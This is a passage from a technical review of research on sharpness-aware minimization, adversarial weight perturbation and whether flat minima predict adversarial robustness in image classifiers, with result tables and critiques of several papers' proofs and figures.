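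Applying AWP to vision-language models raises a different problem. CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, can classify images from datasets it was never trained to label. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves it with almost no resistance to attacks, while adversarial fine-tuning makes it less accurate on unaltered images. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this trade-off with a method called GRACE.

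GRACE keeps CLIP's original weight matrix W₀ fixed in each adapted layer and trains a small correction, BA, a product of two narrow matrices. This technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), limits how far the model can move from its original weights. The weight adversary adds a second correction of the same form:

W₀ + BA + B′A′

Because B′ and A′ are narrow, the perturbation has limited rank, the number of independent directions it can use. GRACE allows a higher rank in layers where squared gradients suggest greater curvature. It also penalizes differences among the image features the model computes for original images, for attacked images, and with perturbed weights.

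Chopra and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it with max-norm attacks of 4/255. The scores for other datasets are the mean of two averages, one over variants of ImageNet such as sketches and artistic renditions, and one over eight datasets that played no part in the fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuning method | ImageNet | Other datasets | Adversarial average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA only | 72.8% | 55.0% | 8.2% |
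| With AWP, fixed rank | 71.0% | 53.0% | 17.2% |
| With AWP, adaptive rank | 72.5% | 54.0% | 22.2% |
| Full GRACE | 74.2% | 57.0% | 22.4% |
| TeCoA with LoRA | 60.0% | 45.0% | 22.5% |

The adversarial average mixes accuracy under attack with accuracy on unaltered photographs chosen for their difficulty. These photographs probably account for nearly all of the 8.2% in the top row, since the other models fine-tuned without attacks scored about zero under attack.

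GRACE's AWP loss adversarially perturbs the images as well as the weights, so ordinary adversarial training may explain much of the increase from 8.2% to 17.2% between the top two rows. TeCoA, an earlier adversarial fine-tuning method for CLIP that doesn't use AWP, reached the same adversarial average as GRACE.

GRACE's clearer advantage is its accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs, which was 14 points higher than TeCoA's. Weight perturbations may have helped preserve that accuracy, but GRACE also includes an ordinary loss on the original images, which could have the same effect. Testing a version that keeps the image attacks and the ordinary loss but removes the weight perturbation would separate these explanations. These tests used only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, so the full set could lower the robust accuracies.

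## Models trained with weight perturbations only, tested against adversarial inputs

AWP's results show what weight perturbations add to adversarial training, but not whether they can replace it. To find out, Zhang and colleagues trained networks with SAM on unaltered images and then tested them on adversarial inputs.

### Robustness without attacks in training

They trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with each method and averaged three runs. Adversarial training used PGD, with a Euclidean limit of 128/255 in the version shown here. The robust accuracies come from AutoAttack with a Euclidean limit of 32/255:

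| Training method | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 76.0% | 3.4% | 93.9% | 13.9% |
| SGD | 76.5% | 11.4% | 94.5% | 31.7% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 77.7% | 19.6% | 95.4% | 43.6% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7% | 25.4% | 94.7% | 51.8% |
| Adversarial training | 64.2% | 57.5% | 89.2% | 84.8% |

On CIFAR-100, SAM more than doubles SGD's robust accuracy and improves clean accuracy. Adversarial training yields much greater robustness but lowers clean accuracy by 12 points. Zhang and colleagues open their paper by comparing SAM with Adam, which makes the gain look larger. SGD is the fairer baseline because it is more robust than Adam.

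The gain does not seem to be an artifact of weak attacks. Replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 6.4 points for SAM and 5.6 for SGD, so most of the difference between them remained. Against StAdv, an attack that warps the image instead of changing pixel values within a norm ball, SAM's accuracy was 29.4% and SGD's was 14.5%.

The gain depends on the network. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, SAM added 11.9 points for ResNet-18 but only 2.4 for a WideResNet and 2.9 for a vision transformer. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, it raised robust accuracy from 2.5% to 10.3%, compared with 32.8% for adversarial training.

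Zhang and colleagues report two different accuracies for SAM under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with ρ = 0.3, giving 47.8% in their main results and 57.8% in a comparison of SAM variants. A later copy of the paper still contains both figures. The lower one is more plausible because the same model scored 53.5% against PGD, and AutoAttack should be the stronger attack.

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with AWP, which raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack from 84.8% to 86.3% for Euclidean adversarial training and from 79.5% to 80.1% for the max-norm version. Weight perturbations added 20 points to ordinary training but at most 1.5 to adversarial training, which suggests that adversarial training already provides most of the protection SAM offers against these attacks.

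For text, they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Two attacks then searched for word substitutions that changed the model's answer, one using a particle swarm and the other a genetic algorithm:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Particle swarm success | Genetic algorithm success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 84.4% | 22.7% | 84.1% |
| SAM | 84.6% | 17.1% | 74.5% |
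| Trained on particle swarm examples | 83.8% | 16.9% | 86.8% |
| Trained on genetic algorithm examples | 84.0% | 22.1% | 71.7% |

SAM does nearly as well as each specialized model against the attack that model was trained on, and better against the other attack. But the specialized models were trained with a weak form of adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training set instead of generating new attacks at every step. The genetic algorithm still succeeds against SAM three times out of four.

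### One robust feature and many weak ones

Zhang and colleagues argue that SAM, like adversarial training, makes a network rely more on robust features, meaning patterns that still predict the label after a small attack. They support this with a simple model. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. A robust feature x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of n weak features has a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. A small attack cannot change the sign of x₁. The weak features predict y accurately when combined, but an attack can shift all of them towards the wrong label.

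A linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x. The weak features are interchangeable, so they all get the same weight, which Zhang and colleagues set to 1. They measure the classifier's reliance on the robust feature by the ratio of its weight to the total weight on the weak features, W = w₁/n.

The best classifier for clean data adds up the evidence from all the features. In log odds, the robust feature contributes x₁ ln(p/(1 − p)) and each weak feature contributes 2ηxᵢ, so

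standard training: W = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2nη)

An attack with a max-norm limit of ε, where ε is less than η, reduces the mean of every weak feature from η to η − ε. Each one then carries less evidence, and

adversarial training: W = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2n(η − ε))

For SAM, Zhang and colleagues let the adversary change only w₁, by at most ε. For small ε, they obtain

SAM: W ≈ (1 + ⅔ε²) × the value for standard training

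With p = 0.95, n = 100 and η = 0.1, standard training gives W = 0.147. Adversarial training with ε = 0.05 doubles this to 0.294. SAM with ε = 0.1 raises it by only 0.67%, to 0.148. By these formulas, adversarial training would match SAM at ε ≈ 0.0007.

Adversarial training also improves robust accuracy much more than SAM does. Under an attack with ε = 0.05, the standard classifier's accuracy falls from 96.0% to 93.5%, while the adversarially trained classifier's falls from 95.1% to 95.0%. SAM raises robust accuracy by about 0.04 percentage points over the standard classifier, so the model cannot account for gains of 14 to 20 points in real networks.

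Even the 0.67% is too high, because the proof drops a factor of 1/(2n) from an exponent partway through. Restoring it reduces the relative increase from ⅔ε² to ε²/(3n), which is about 0.003% in this example.

SAM raises w₁ because accuracy falls slightly faster when w₁ is too small than when it is too large, so a value a little above the optimum is safer under perturbation. This has little to do with the feature's resistance to attack. If the adversary instead changes the shared weight of the weak features by up to 0.1 while w₁ stays fixed, SAM raises that shared weight for the same reason, and W falls by about 0.3%. If the adversary can change every weight, SAM has no lasting effect unless training also penalizes large weights, because multiplying all the weights by a large number makes a perturbation of fixed size negligible without changing any prediction.

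The model therefore gives little support to the claimed duality. Adversarial training directly reduces the value of the weak features, while SAM's effect is tiny and its direction depends on which weights the adversary can change. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis does not apply directly to multilayer networks, where weight perturbations could have a stronger effect.

### Larger attacks

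The attacks in these experiments are very small. A Euclidean change of 32/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR image, alters each value by about 0.6/255, less than one step of an 8-bit pixel. The max-norm tests used a limit of 1/255, while the usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255.

The benefit shrinks quickly as the perturbation limit grows. In an earlier workshop paper, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2023), three of the same researchers, Wei, Zhu and Zhang, tested the networks with PGD at two limits for each norm. On CIFAR-100, SAM with ρ = 0.4 raised robust accuracy from 13.6% to 28.3% at a max-norm limit of 1/255, but only from 1.7% to 6.5% at 2/255. Adversarial training reached about 50% at the larger limit.

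Their Euclidean results give a rough idea of how much larger an attack the SAM network can withstand. On CIFAR-100, the standard network's robust accuracy fell from 44.5% at 16/255 to 21.2% at 32/255. The SAM network had 36.2% at 32/255, which the standard network would reach at about 22/255, by linear interpolation. On CIFAR-10, the standard network would match the SAM network's 32/255 accuracy at about 24/255. SAM thus lets these networks tolerate perturbations about 35–50% larger at the same accuracy. This modest improvement adds many percentage points where robust accuracy falls steeply as attacks grow, but almost none where it is already close to zero.

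An independent experiment confirms both the gain and its limits. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with SGD, with SAM at ρ = 0.3, and with adversarial training at 8/255. They tested the networks with 100 steps of PGD:

| Max-norm limit | SGD | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 79.1% | – |
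| 3/255 | 3.7% | 7.5% | 83.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 78.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 61.6% |

These attacks had to produce a particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. This probably explains why SGD did so much better at 1/255 than the 37.9% it had in Zhang and colleagues' tests. On the house numbers in SVHN, SAM still helped at the usual limit of 8/255, but it raised accuracy only from 4.0% to 8.3%, compared with 63.2% for adversarial training. SAM is therefore not a substitute for adversarial training at this limit.

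### Adversarial training with a small radius

Zhang and colleagues recommend SAM as a lightweight substitute when clean accuracy matters more than robustness. The strongest competitor in that case is adversarial training with a small radius, which does not sacrifice as much clean accuracy as the version in their main comparison. They tested this on CIFAR-100, again using AutoAttack with a Euclidean limit of 32/255:

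| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 77.8% | 30.1% |
| Adversarial training, max norm, 1/255 | 72.1% | 58.6% |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean, 16/255 | 74.3% | 57.9% |

The Euclidean version has 2.2 points lower clean accuracy than SGD and 46.5 points higher robust accuracy. SAM is still the better choice for someone who won't accept any loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100.

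On CIFAR-10, SAM's advantage over adversarial training in clean accuracy nearly disappears. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy was 94.5% for adversarial training with a Euclidean limit of 16/255, 94.7% for SAM with ρ = 0.4, and 94.6% for standard training. Against PGD at 32/255, robust accuracy was 84.5% for adversarial training, 64.4% for SAM, and 51.7% for standard training.

SAM's lower computation is also less of an advantage here. Zhang and colleagues compare SAM with adversarial training that uses ten PGD steps. One step would be enough when the radius is small enough to avoid catastrophic overfitting, and it takes about as much computation as SAM. They ran AWP only at 8/255 and 128/255, so a natural next test would be AWP with a small input radius, which might recover some of the lost clean accuracy on CIFAR-100.

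### Corrupted images

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether SAM helps with ordinary image corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog. They used 1,000 images from CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, at the middle of its five severity levels. Averaged over nine corruptions, accuracy was 34.9% with SGD and 32.6% with SAM at ρ = 0.3. The other three values of ρ they tried also did worse than SGD. Adaptive SAM reached 36.7%. Adversarial training at 8/255 reached only 15.7%, and they present its lower accuracy as an advantage of SAM over adversarial training.

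Zhang and colleagues' accuracies are suspiciously low. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, tested the same architecture on all 15 corruptions at all five severity levels, and measured 74.6% with standard training and 73.8% with adversarial training at 8/255. Those results are 40 and 58 points higher, and a different selection of images is unlikely to explain such large gaps. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 84.5% on the original images to 16.1% after a change in brightness. An error in preparing the corrupted images seems more likely, so neither SAM's small deficit nor adversarial training's large one is reliable.

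Kireev and colleagues found that the effect of adversarial training depends heavily on the perturbation radius. Training with a radius of 1/255 raised accuracy on corrupted images to 82.7%, eight points above standard training, and lowered clean accuracy from 95.1% to 93.3%. Adversarial training with a small radius is therefore also a strong alternative to SAM for improving accuracy on corrupted images.

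### Robust features or smaller gradients

Crawford and colleagues tested the robust-feature explanation directly. For each network they attacked, they trained four copies from different random starting weights and averaged the copies' predictions. If an adversarial image also changes their average prediction, the attack has probably altered a feature that all the networks use. If the average hardly changes, the attack has exploited a quirk of one network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

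They compared each change with the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. At a limit of 3/255 on CIFAR-10, 32.3% of successful attacks on the SGD network changed the average prediction by less than 5% of that difference, compared with 8.0% for the SAM network. SAM therefore seems to remove many of the bugs.

SAM did not make the features harder to alter. Crawford and colleagues used the four copies to guide an attack and measured the smallest perturbation that changed the original network's prediction. Its average max-norm size was 0.013 (about 3/255) for both SGD and SAM, compared with 0.051 for adversarial training. This fits the accuracy results, in which SAM's benefit had almost disappeared by 3/255.

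One weakness of the first measurement is that the copies of the SAM network were also trained with SAM. If SAM makes networks more alike, attacks on one will fool the others more often, and the share of apparent bugs will fall for that reason alone. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) partly addresses this concern by testing whether attacks carry over to other architectures. It reports that, at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, adversarial images made for an ordinary ResNet-18 fooled a ResNet-50 54.3% of the time, while images made for a SAM-trained ResNet-18 fooled it 76.1% of the time.

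Smaller input gradients could explain the gain without any change in features. To first order, an attack succeeds when its size times the size of the margin's gradient exceeds the classifier's margin. Shrinking the gradient by a third, or increasing the margin by half, would let the network tolerate 50% larger attacks, close to the improvement estimated above for CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues measured neither quantity, so their results cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

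The difference between Adam and SGD shows that robustness to small attacks can change a lot without any adversary in training. On CIFAR-10, SGD's robust accuracy is 17.8 points higher than Adam's, and SAM with ρ = 0.4 adds another 20.1 points. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023) links SGD's advantage to a smaller upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input.

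Training that directly penalizes the input gradient also produces robustness. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) applies such a penalty on unaltered images. With a Swin Transformer, an image classifier, this training did slightly better against PGD than FGSM training did just before it collapsed. Training with the penalty did not collapse. Kireev and colleagues found that penalizing input gradients had only a limited effect on corrupted images, so if SAM does fail to help on such images, that would also be consistent with smaller gradients.

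The first-layer bound from Ma and Ying suggests that flatter networks have smaller input gradients, but does not guarantee it. In *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023) point out that the factor in front of the bound varies so much between networks that the bound can rise while sharpness falls. They derive a more stable version that includes every layer's sensitivity to its own input. Both versions assume squared loss, while Zhang and colleagues trained their image classifiers with cross-entropy. A more direct test of this explanation would be to measure input gradients and margins in networks trained with SGD and SAM, after rescaling their outputs to equal confidence.

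## Whether flat minima predict adversarial robustness

SAM makes networks flatter, as measured by the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, and also more resistant to very small attacks. It is tempting to conclude that a flat network is a robust one, but four different claims often get mixed together here:

1. Flat models are more accurate on unaltered test images.
2. Among adversarially trained models, flat ones have a smaller robust generalization gap (robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images).
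3. Flat models have higher robust accuracy on test images.
4. Making a model flatter makes it more robust.

None of these claims implies the next. For example, a model with 40% robust accuracy on both training and test images has no gap between the two, but it is less robust than a model with 90% on training images and 50% on test images. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) makes the third claim directly when it treats a flatter plot of the loss around the weights as a sign of higher robust accuracy.

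The word "flat" also has several meanings. You and Lee apply it to the loss around an input, where flatness is nearly robustness by definition. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measures flatness around the weights, squaring the Hessian's diagonal entries so that positive and negative curvature cannot cancel.

### Clean test accuracy

Early support for the first claim came mainly from convolutional networks trained on small datasets. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) also tested it on larger models in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They mainly measured worst-case sharpness over groups of 256 training examples, limiting the weight perturbation in the max norm and scaling each weight's limit by its size, as in Adaptive SAM. They also computed a version with normalized logits, because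 otherwise a more confident model looks flatter.

They looked for either of two patterns. Under the strong hypothesis, sharpness and test error rise together. Under the weak one, the flattest models generalize well, though some sharp models may too. They found neither pattern in any of three large collections of models:

- For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative.
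- For 72 CLIP models, all but one of them fine-tuned on ImageNet, sharpness did not predict ImageNet error. Flatter models did consistently worse on unusual images such as sketches.
- For 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

The learning rate probably explains the CLIP result. Higher learning rates gave flatter models, but they also moved the models farther from CLIP's original features, which work well on unusual images. Sharpness was also correlated with the learning rate in the other experiments where Andriushchenko and colleagues varied it, whether or not a high rate helped.

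They then trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation, sharpness and test error were strongly correlated. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 in one comparison and −0.36 in another. For the transformers, it was as low as −0.68.

A simple model shows why no single sharpness measure can predict generalization on every dataset. Suppose each coefficient of a linear predictor is the product of two weights. With a suitable scaling, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. For the coefficients (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), the sums are 2 and 4, while the largest values are 2 and 1. Average-case sharpness is therefore lower for the predictor that uses one feature, and worst-case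 sharpness is lower for the one that uses all four, but which predictor generalizes better depends on the data.

Other studies found similar problems with a wider set of measures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures and found none reliable in every setting. *Position* (2025) argues that many measures are fragile, since modest changes in training can alter them while generalization stays about the same. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) reports a more favourable result, a new measure that correlates with the generalization gap within each of several convolutional architectures. That fits the ResNet results, in which flatness was informative among similar models.

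### Sharpness of the robust loss

For adversarially trained models, the relevant loss is the one on attacked images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured how much this robust loss rises when the weights change. Let R(w) be the average loss on test images after an attack on the model with weights w. Their two measures are

average case: average over random v of R(w + v) − R(w)

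worst case: max over v of R(w + v) − R(w)

The average-case and worst-case measures are both called "flatness", although higher values mean a sharper loss. Both limit the weight perturbation v relative to the weights w in each layer, as AWP does (‖v_l‖ ≤ ξ‖w_l‖), and recompute the attacks for the perturbed weights. The average-case measure uses ten random perturbations with ξ = 0.5. The worst-case measure searches for v and the image perturbations together. It uses a much smaller ξ, 0.00075, because the loss rises very quickly in adversarial directions.

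Stutz and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with max-norm attacks of 8/255, varying the training method, regularization, activation function, learning rate schedule and other settings. Across these models, robust test loss had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case sharpness but only 0.54 with worst-case sharpness, which is surprising because AWP trains against worst-case weight perturbations. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue did not correlate with robustness, and rescaling one network moved it between 505 and 7,936 without changing robustness.

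These are some of their results, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack:

| Training | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness | Robust, training images | Robust, test images | Robust, test images, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 1.20 | 56.8% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| AWP | 0.35 | 2.68 | 56.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| TRADES | 0.57 | 2.25 | 84.2% | 43.3% | 46.6% |
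| Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 1.80 | 53.9% | 41.4% | 43.1% |
| SiLU activation | 1.71 | 4.20 | 94.4% | 40.0% | 46.3% |
| Label smoothing | 0.65 | 2.72 | 92.0% | 38.8% | 46.0% |
| Plain adversarial training | 1.21 | 6.48 | 89.3% | 37.2% | 45.4% |

The second claim is well supported here. Across the 19 models that Stutz and colleagues list, the rank correlation between average-case sharpness and the robust generalization gap is about 0.87. The third claim has weaker support, since the correlation with robust test error is about 0.72. Entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to find flat regions, gave the lowest average-case sharpness but ranked tenth in robust accuracy, partly because it fitted the training images less well.

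Most of the differences in robust accuracy came from robust overfitting. At the end of training, the most robust group of models averaged 45.7% and the least robust group 39.0%. With early stopping, the averages were 46.4% and 45.6%. Stutz and colleagues found that early stopping also selects flatter weights, so flatness tracks robustness during a training run. It is much less useful for choosing between methods when training for each is stopped at its best point.

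Another weakness is that the correlation of 0.85 is with robust loss, so it includes improvements that come from making wrong answers less confident without correcting them. Label smoothing nearly halved average-case sharpness but raised robust accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. The overfitted baseline's robust loss was around 4 because it was confidently wrong about many attacked images, whereas a network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3.

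New activation functions are a less clear exception. Stutz and colleagues write that SiLU, MiSH and GeLU seem to improve flatness with no clear advantage in robustness, but their measurements show the improvement in flatness only in the worst case. By the average-case measure, all three networks were sharper than the baseline.

Their results are also relevant to the fourth claim. Entropy-SGD and weight clipping, which limits the size of individual weights, both flatten the loss. Without early stopping, they raised robust accuracy by 4.2 and 6.3 points, respectively, over plain adversarial training. With early stopping, they lowered it by 2.3 and 1.9 points, and AWP raised it by only 1.0. These differences are small for a test on 1,000 images, but they suggest that flattening helped mainly by preventing the overfitting that early stopping also prevents.

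### From input changes to changes in the last layer

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, tried to prove how far flatness protects a network. They split the network into a feature extractor φ, which covers everything up to the penultimate layer, and a matrix w that turns the features into logits. For cross-entropy loss, the Hessian with respect to w has a simple form. Its trace, multiplied by ‖w‖², gives the measure they call relative sharpness:

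κ = ‖w‖² ‖φ(x)‖² Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the probability the network gives to class j. Rescaling the features against w leaves κ unchanged.

The next step turns an attack on the input into a change in w. Any attacked feature vector can be written as

φ(x + δ) = φ(x) + tAφ(x)

where A is a rotation or reflection and t is the size of the change relative to the length of φ(x). The logits are then

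wφ(x + δ) = (w + twA)φ(x)

so the attack has the same effect on this example as adding twA to the weights. This extends the earlier argument about a linear layer to deep networks, provided the features change slowly. If they change by at most L times the change in the input, and φ(x) has length at least r, then t ≤ Lε/r for an attack of size ε. As with a linear layer, the conversion works for one example at a time.

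Walter and colleagues then expand the loss around w. The expansion has a first-order term that depends on the gradient, a second-order term of at most ½t²κ, and a remainder. At a minimum they drop the first-order term, which leaves

rise in loss ≤ L²ε²κ/(2r²) + kmL⁶ε³/(24r³)

for k classes and m features. Lower κ therefore allows a larger attack before the loss can rise by a given amount τ. While the first term dominates, the permitted radius is about (r/L)√(2τ/κ). (The paper gives a cube-root dependence on κ instead, because of an algebra slip in solving the cubic equation.) As κ approaches zero, the second term takes over and the radius stops growing at

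(r/L)(24τ/(kmL³))^⅓

Doubling L cuts this ceiling to a quarter. Even a perfectly flat last layer thus protects only a limited neighbourhood of each input, and κ measured at one input gives no information about points farther away. Walter and colleagues call this local but not global robustness. They don't present the bound as a tight guarantee for real networks.

To test the idea, they multiplied w by a factor s in a trained ResNet-18, which changes the network's confidence but leaves its decisions and decision boundary unchanged. They then followed very small Euclidean attacks of up to 0.025. A large s kept the loss almost constant along the attack path until it suddenly rose. The width of this flat basin varied between images and correlated with the sharpness at the original image, strongly on CIFAR-10 and more weakly on CIFAR-100.

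### Confident mistakes look flat

The formula for κ does not include the correct label, so a confident mistake looks as flat as a confident correct answer, as in the language models trained with SAM. With two classes, the probability term is largest when both have probability 0.5, while the loss keeps rising as the correct class becomes less likely, from 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 to 0.69 at 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01. Sharpness therefore rises as an attack pushes an image toward the decision boundary and falls again once the image has crossed it.

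Walter and colleagues found this pattern during PGD attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Relative sharpness peaked within a few steps, then fell nearly to zero while the loss kept increasing. They call the region beyond the peak the "Uncanny Valley" because the network is confidently wrong there, but the flat loss surface makes it look safe. *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) had first described the pattern and reported that attacks on language models rarely reach a truly flat region.

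"Flat" here means that the loss has low curvature, not that it barely changes. Suppose the logit of the correct class is 10 below that of the wrong class. The loss is about 10. Its curvature with respect to the difference between the two logits is only 0.00005, but its slope is almost −1, so lowering the correct logit by 1 raises the loss by about 1. Such a point can be very sharp by SAM's worst-case measure.

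High confidence can also make a whole network look flat. If the two logits differ by 2, multiplying w by 5 multiplies ‖w‖² by 25 but divides the probability term by about 2,300, so κ falls by a factor of about 90. Walter and colleagues prove that any sharpness measure bounded by a polynomial in the sizes of the weights and the Hessian behaves this way on correctly classified examples, because the Hessian shrinks exponentially as confidence grows.

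They then attacked scaled networks with PGD at 8/255. Robust accuracy rose from 0% for the original network to 93%, the same as its accuracy on unaltered images, when they multiplied w by 100. But the adversarial images made for the original network still fooled the scaled ones every time. Flattening had only masked the gradient that the attack relies on. This refutes the fourth claim in its general form, because the intervention made the network much flatter but no more robust.

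Adversarial training gives the opposite case, a network that is far more robust but slightly sharper as measured by the trace of the Hessian. The trace was about 1.0 for an adversarially trained ResNet and 0.6 for an ordinary one, yet the basins around the adversarially trained network's inputs were about 20 times wider. Walter and colleagues attribute the similar curvature to that network's lower confidence.

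### The first-order term in the guarantee

In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) found a gap in Walter and colleagues' proof. The proof drops the first-order term for every example, which is invalid because at a minimum of the training loss the per-example gradients sum to zero but need not each be zero.

A dataset of three identical inputs, x = 1, is enough to show this. Two have label 1 and the third has label 0. A linear classifier fits them best by giving label 1 a probability of ⅔, where the gradients from the two examples with label 1 cancel the gradient from the example with label 0. Changing one of the inputs with label 1 from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.0023, which is more than 210 times the published bound of 0.000011.

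Opazo tested whether the missing first-order term matters in real networks by perturbing the features of five ResNets on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images. For perturbations of 0.1% of the feature vector's length, the median first-order term was 10.6 times the curvature term. A radius calculated from curvature alone to keep the rise in loss below 0.1 failed for 24% of the network–image pairs.

The repaired bound keeps the gradient. For a change d in the features,

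rise in loss ≤ ‖d‖‖g‖ + D²‖d‖²/8

where g is the loss gradient with respect to the features and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. It held in every test. For the smallest perturbations it was typically within 4% of the actual rise, but for changes of 1% of the feature length it was about 38 times too high. Turning it into a guarantee for images still requires a reliable value of L.

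The second problem is that κ can change when the network's predictions do not. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class shifts all the logits equally, so the probabilities don't change. In the three-example dataset, the weights (0, 0.69) and (10, 10.69) give identical predictions, but ‖w‖² is 0.48 for the first pair and 214 for the second. Subtracting the average weight vector from every class removes this ambiguity. In ordinary trained ResNets, the ambiguity inflated κ by only 10–12% at first, and by less as training continued with weight decay.

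The version of w matters more when someone uses κ to test causation. Han and colleagues had added κ to the training objective to discourage flatness and see whether generalization suffered. Opazo took 45 pairs of models with identical predictions but different versions of w, and trained each model for one step with this objective. The two models' predictions diverged in every pair because the size of the common vector changed the update. When Opazo used the centred weights instead, the predictions within each pair stayed identical.

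In longer CIFAR-10 runs, rewarding high κ lowered test accuracy by 10.6 points on average, and accuracy recovered after Opazo removed the reward and changed the optimizer settings as planned. The reward therefore harmed generalization, but it is less clear that it did so by removing flatness, since it can also act through the size of the weights. These experiments tested accuracy on clean images, so they don't show whether flatness causes adversarial robustness.

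### Augmented data and distributed training

Data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images, offers another test of the third claim. Yoo and Yoon (2025) argue in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* that augmentation flattens the loss in weight space if it produces enough images close to the originals. Their proof matches each small input change with a weight change that has the same effect on the output. The size of that weight change depends on how sensitive the output is to the inputs and to the weights.

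They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with five kinds of augmentation. The first column of sharpness averages the loss over nearby weights, and the second uses a local sharpness measure from Keskar and colleagues. The last three columns are error rates:

| Augmentation | Averaged loss | Local sharpness | Corrupted images | Euclidean PGD | Max-norm PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 10.28 | 30.5% | 77.7% | 98.5% |
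| AugMix | 0.52 | 7.42 | 15.2% | 70.7% | 99.6% |
| RandAugment | 0.46 | 7.32 | 19.7% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| PixMix | 0.37 | 9.19 | 10.6% | 65.2% | 99.5% |
| DeepAugment | 0.71 | 11.13 | 31.9% | 91.1% | 100.0% |
| StyleAugment | 1.14 | 19.84 | 30.5% | 91.1% | 100.0% |

The three augmentations that flattened the loss by both measures also reduced errors on corrupted images and under Euclidean attacks. None of them helped against max-norm attacks, which fooled every network almost every time. DeepAugment made the loss flatter by one measure and sharper by the other, and it did worse than no augmentation under both kinds of attack.

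The pattern also failed on Tiny ImageNet, where Yoo and Yoon report that AugMix and PixMix gave flatter models too, but errors under Euclidean attacks rose from 57.9% to 61.1% and 63.6%, respectively. Even where flatness and robustness improved together, augmentation may have caused both. Training on more varied images could make the networks more tolerant of corruption even if the loss around their weights did not become flatter.

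In distributed adversarial training, flatness and robustness can move in opposite directions. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (Cao, Yuan and Sayed, 2025) compares centralized training, in which all processors update one shared model, with two decentralized methods, consensus and diffusion. In both decentralized methods, each processor keeps its own model and data and repeatedly averages its weights with its neighbours'. The two methods differ in whether a processor computes its update before or after averaging.

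Their theory predicts that decentralized training with large batches finds flatter minima when attacks are weak. Experiments on CIFAR-10 with 16 processors were consistent with this. With attacks limited to a max-norm of 3/255, the decentralized models were flatter and had 68.5–69.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training, compared with 59.6% for the centralized model. At 8/255, diffusion, a decentralized method, gave a noticeably sharper model than centralized training, judging by plots of the robust loss along random weight directions. The diffusion model was still more robust, with 38.7% accuracy versus 35.9%.

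Cao and colleagues explain this by how well each method fitted the training data. Centralized training had a much higher training error at 8/255, so its flat minimum was a poor one. Consensus reached 43.1% even though it fitted the training data less well than diffusion, and its models were generally a little flatter than diffusion's. Neither flatness nor training error alone can rank all three methods. Wu and colleagues had also found with AWP that flatness alone is not enough.

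### What each side can still maintain

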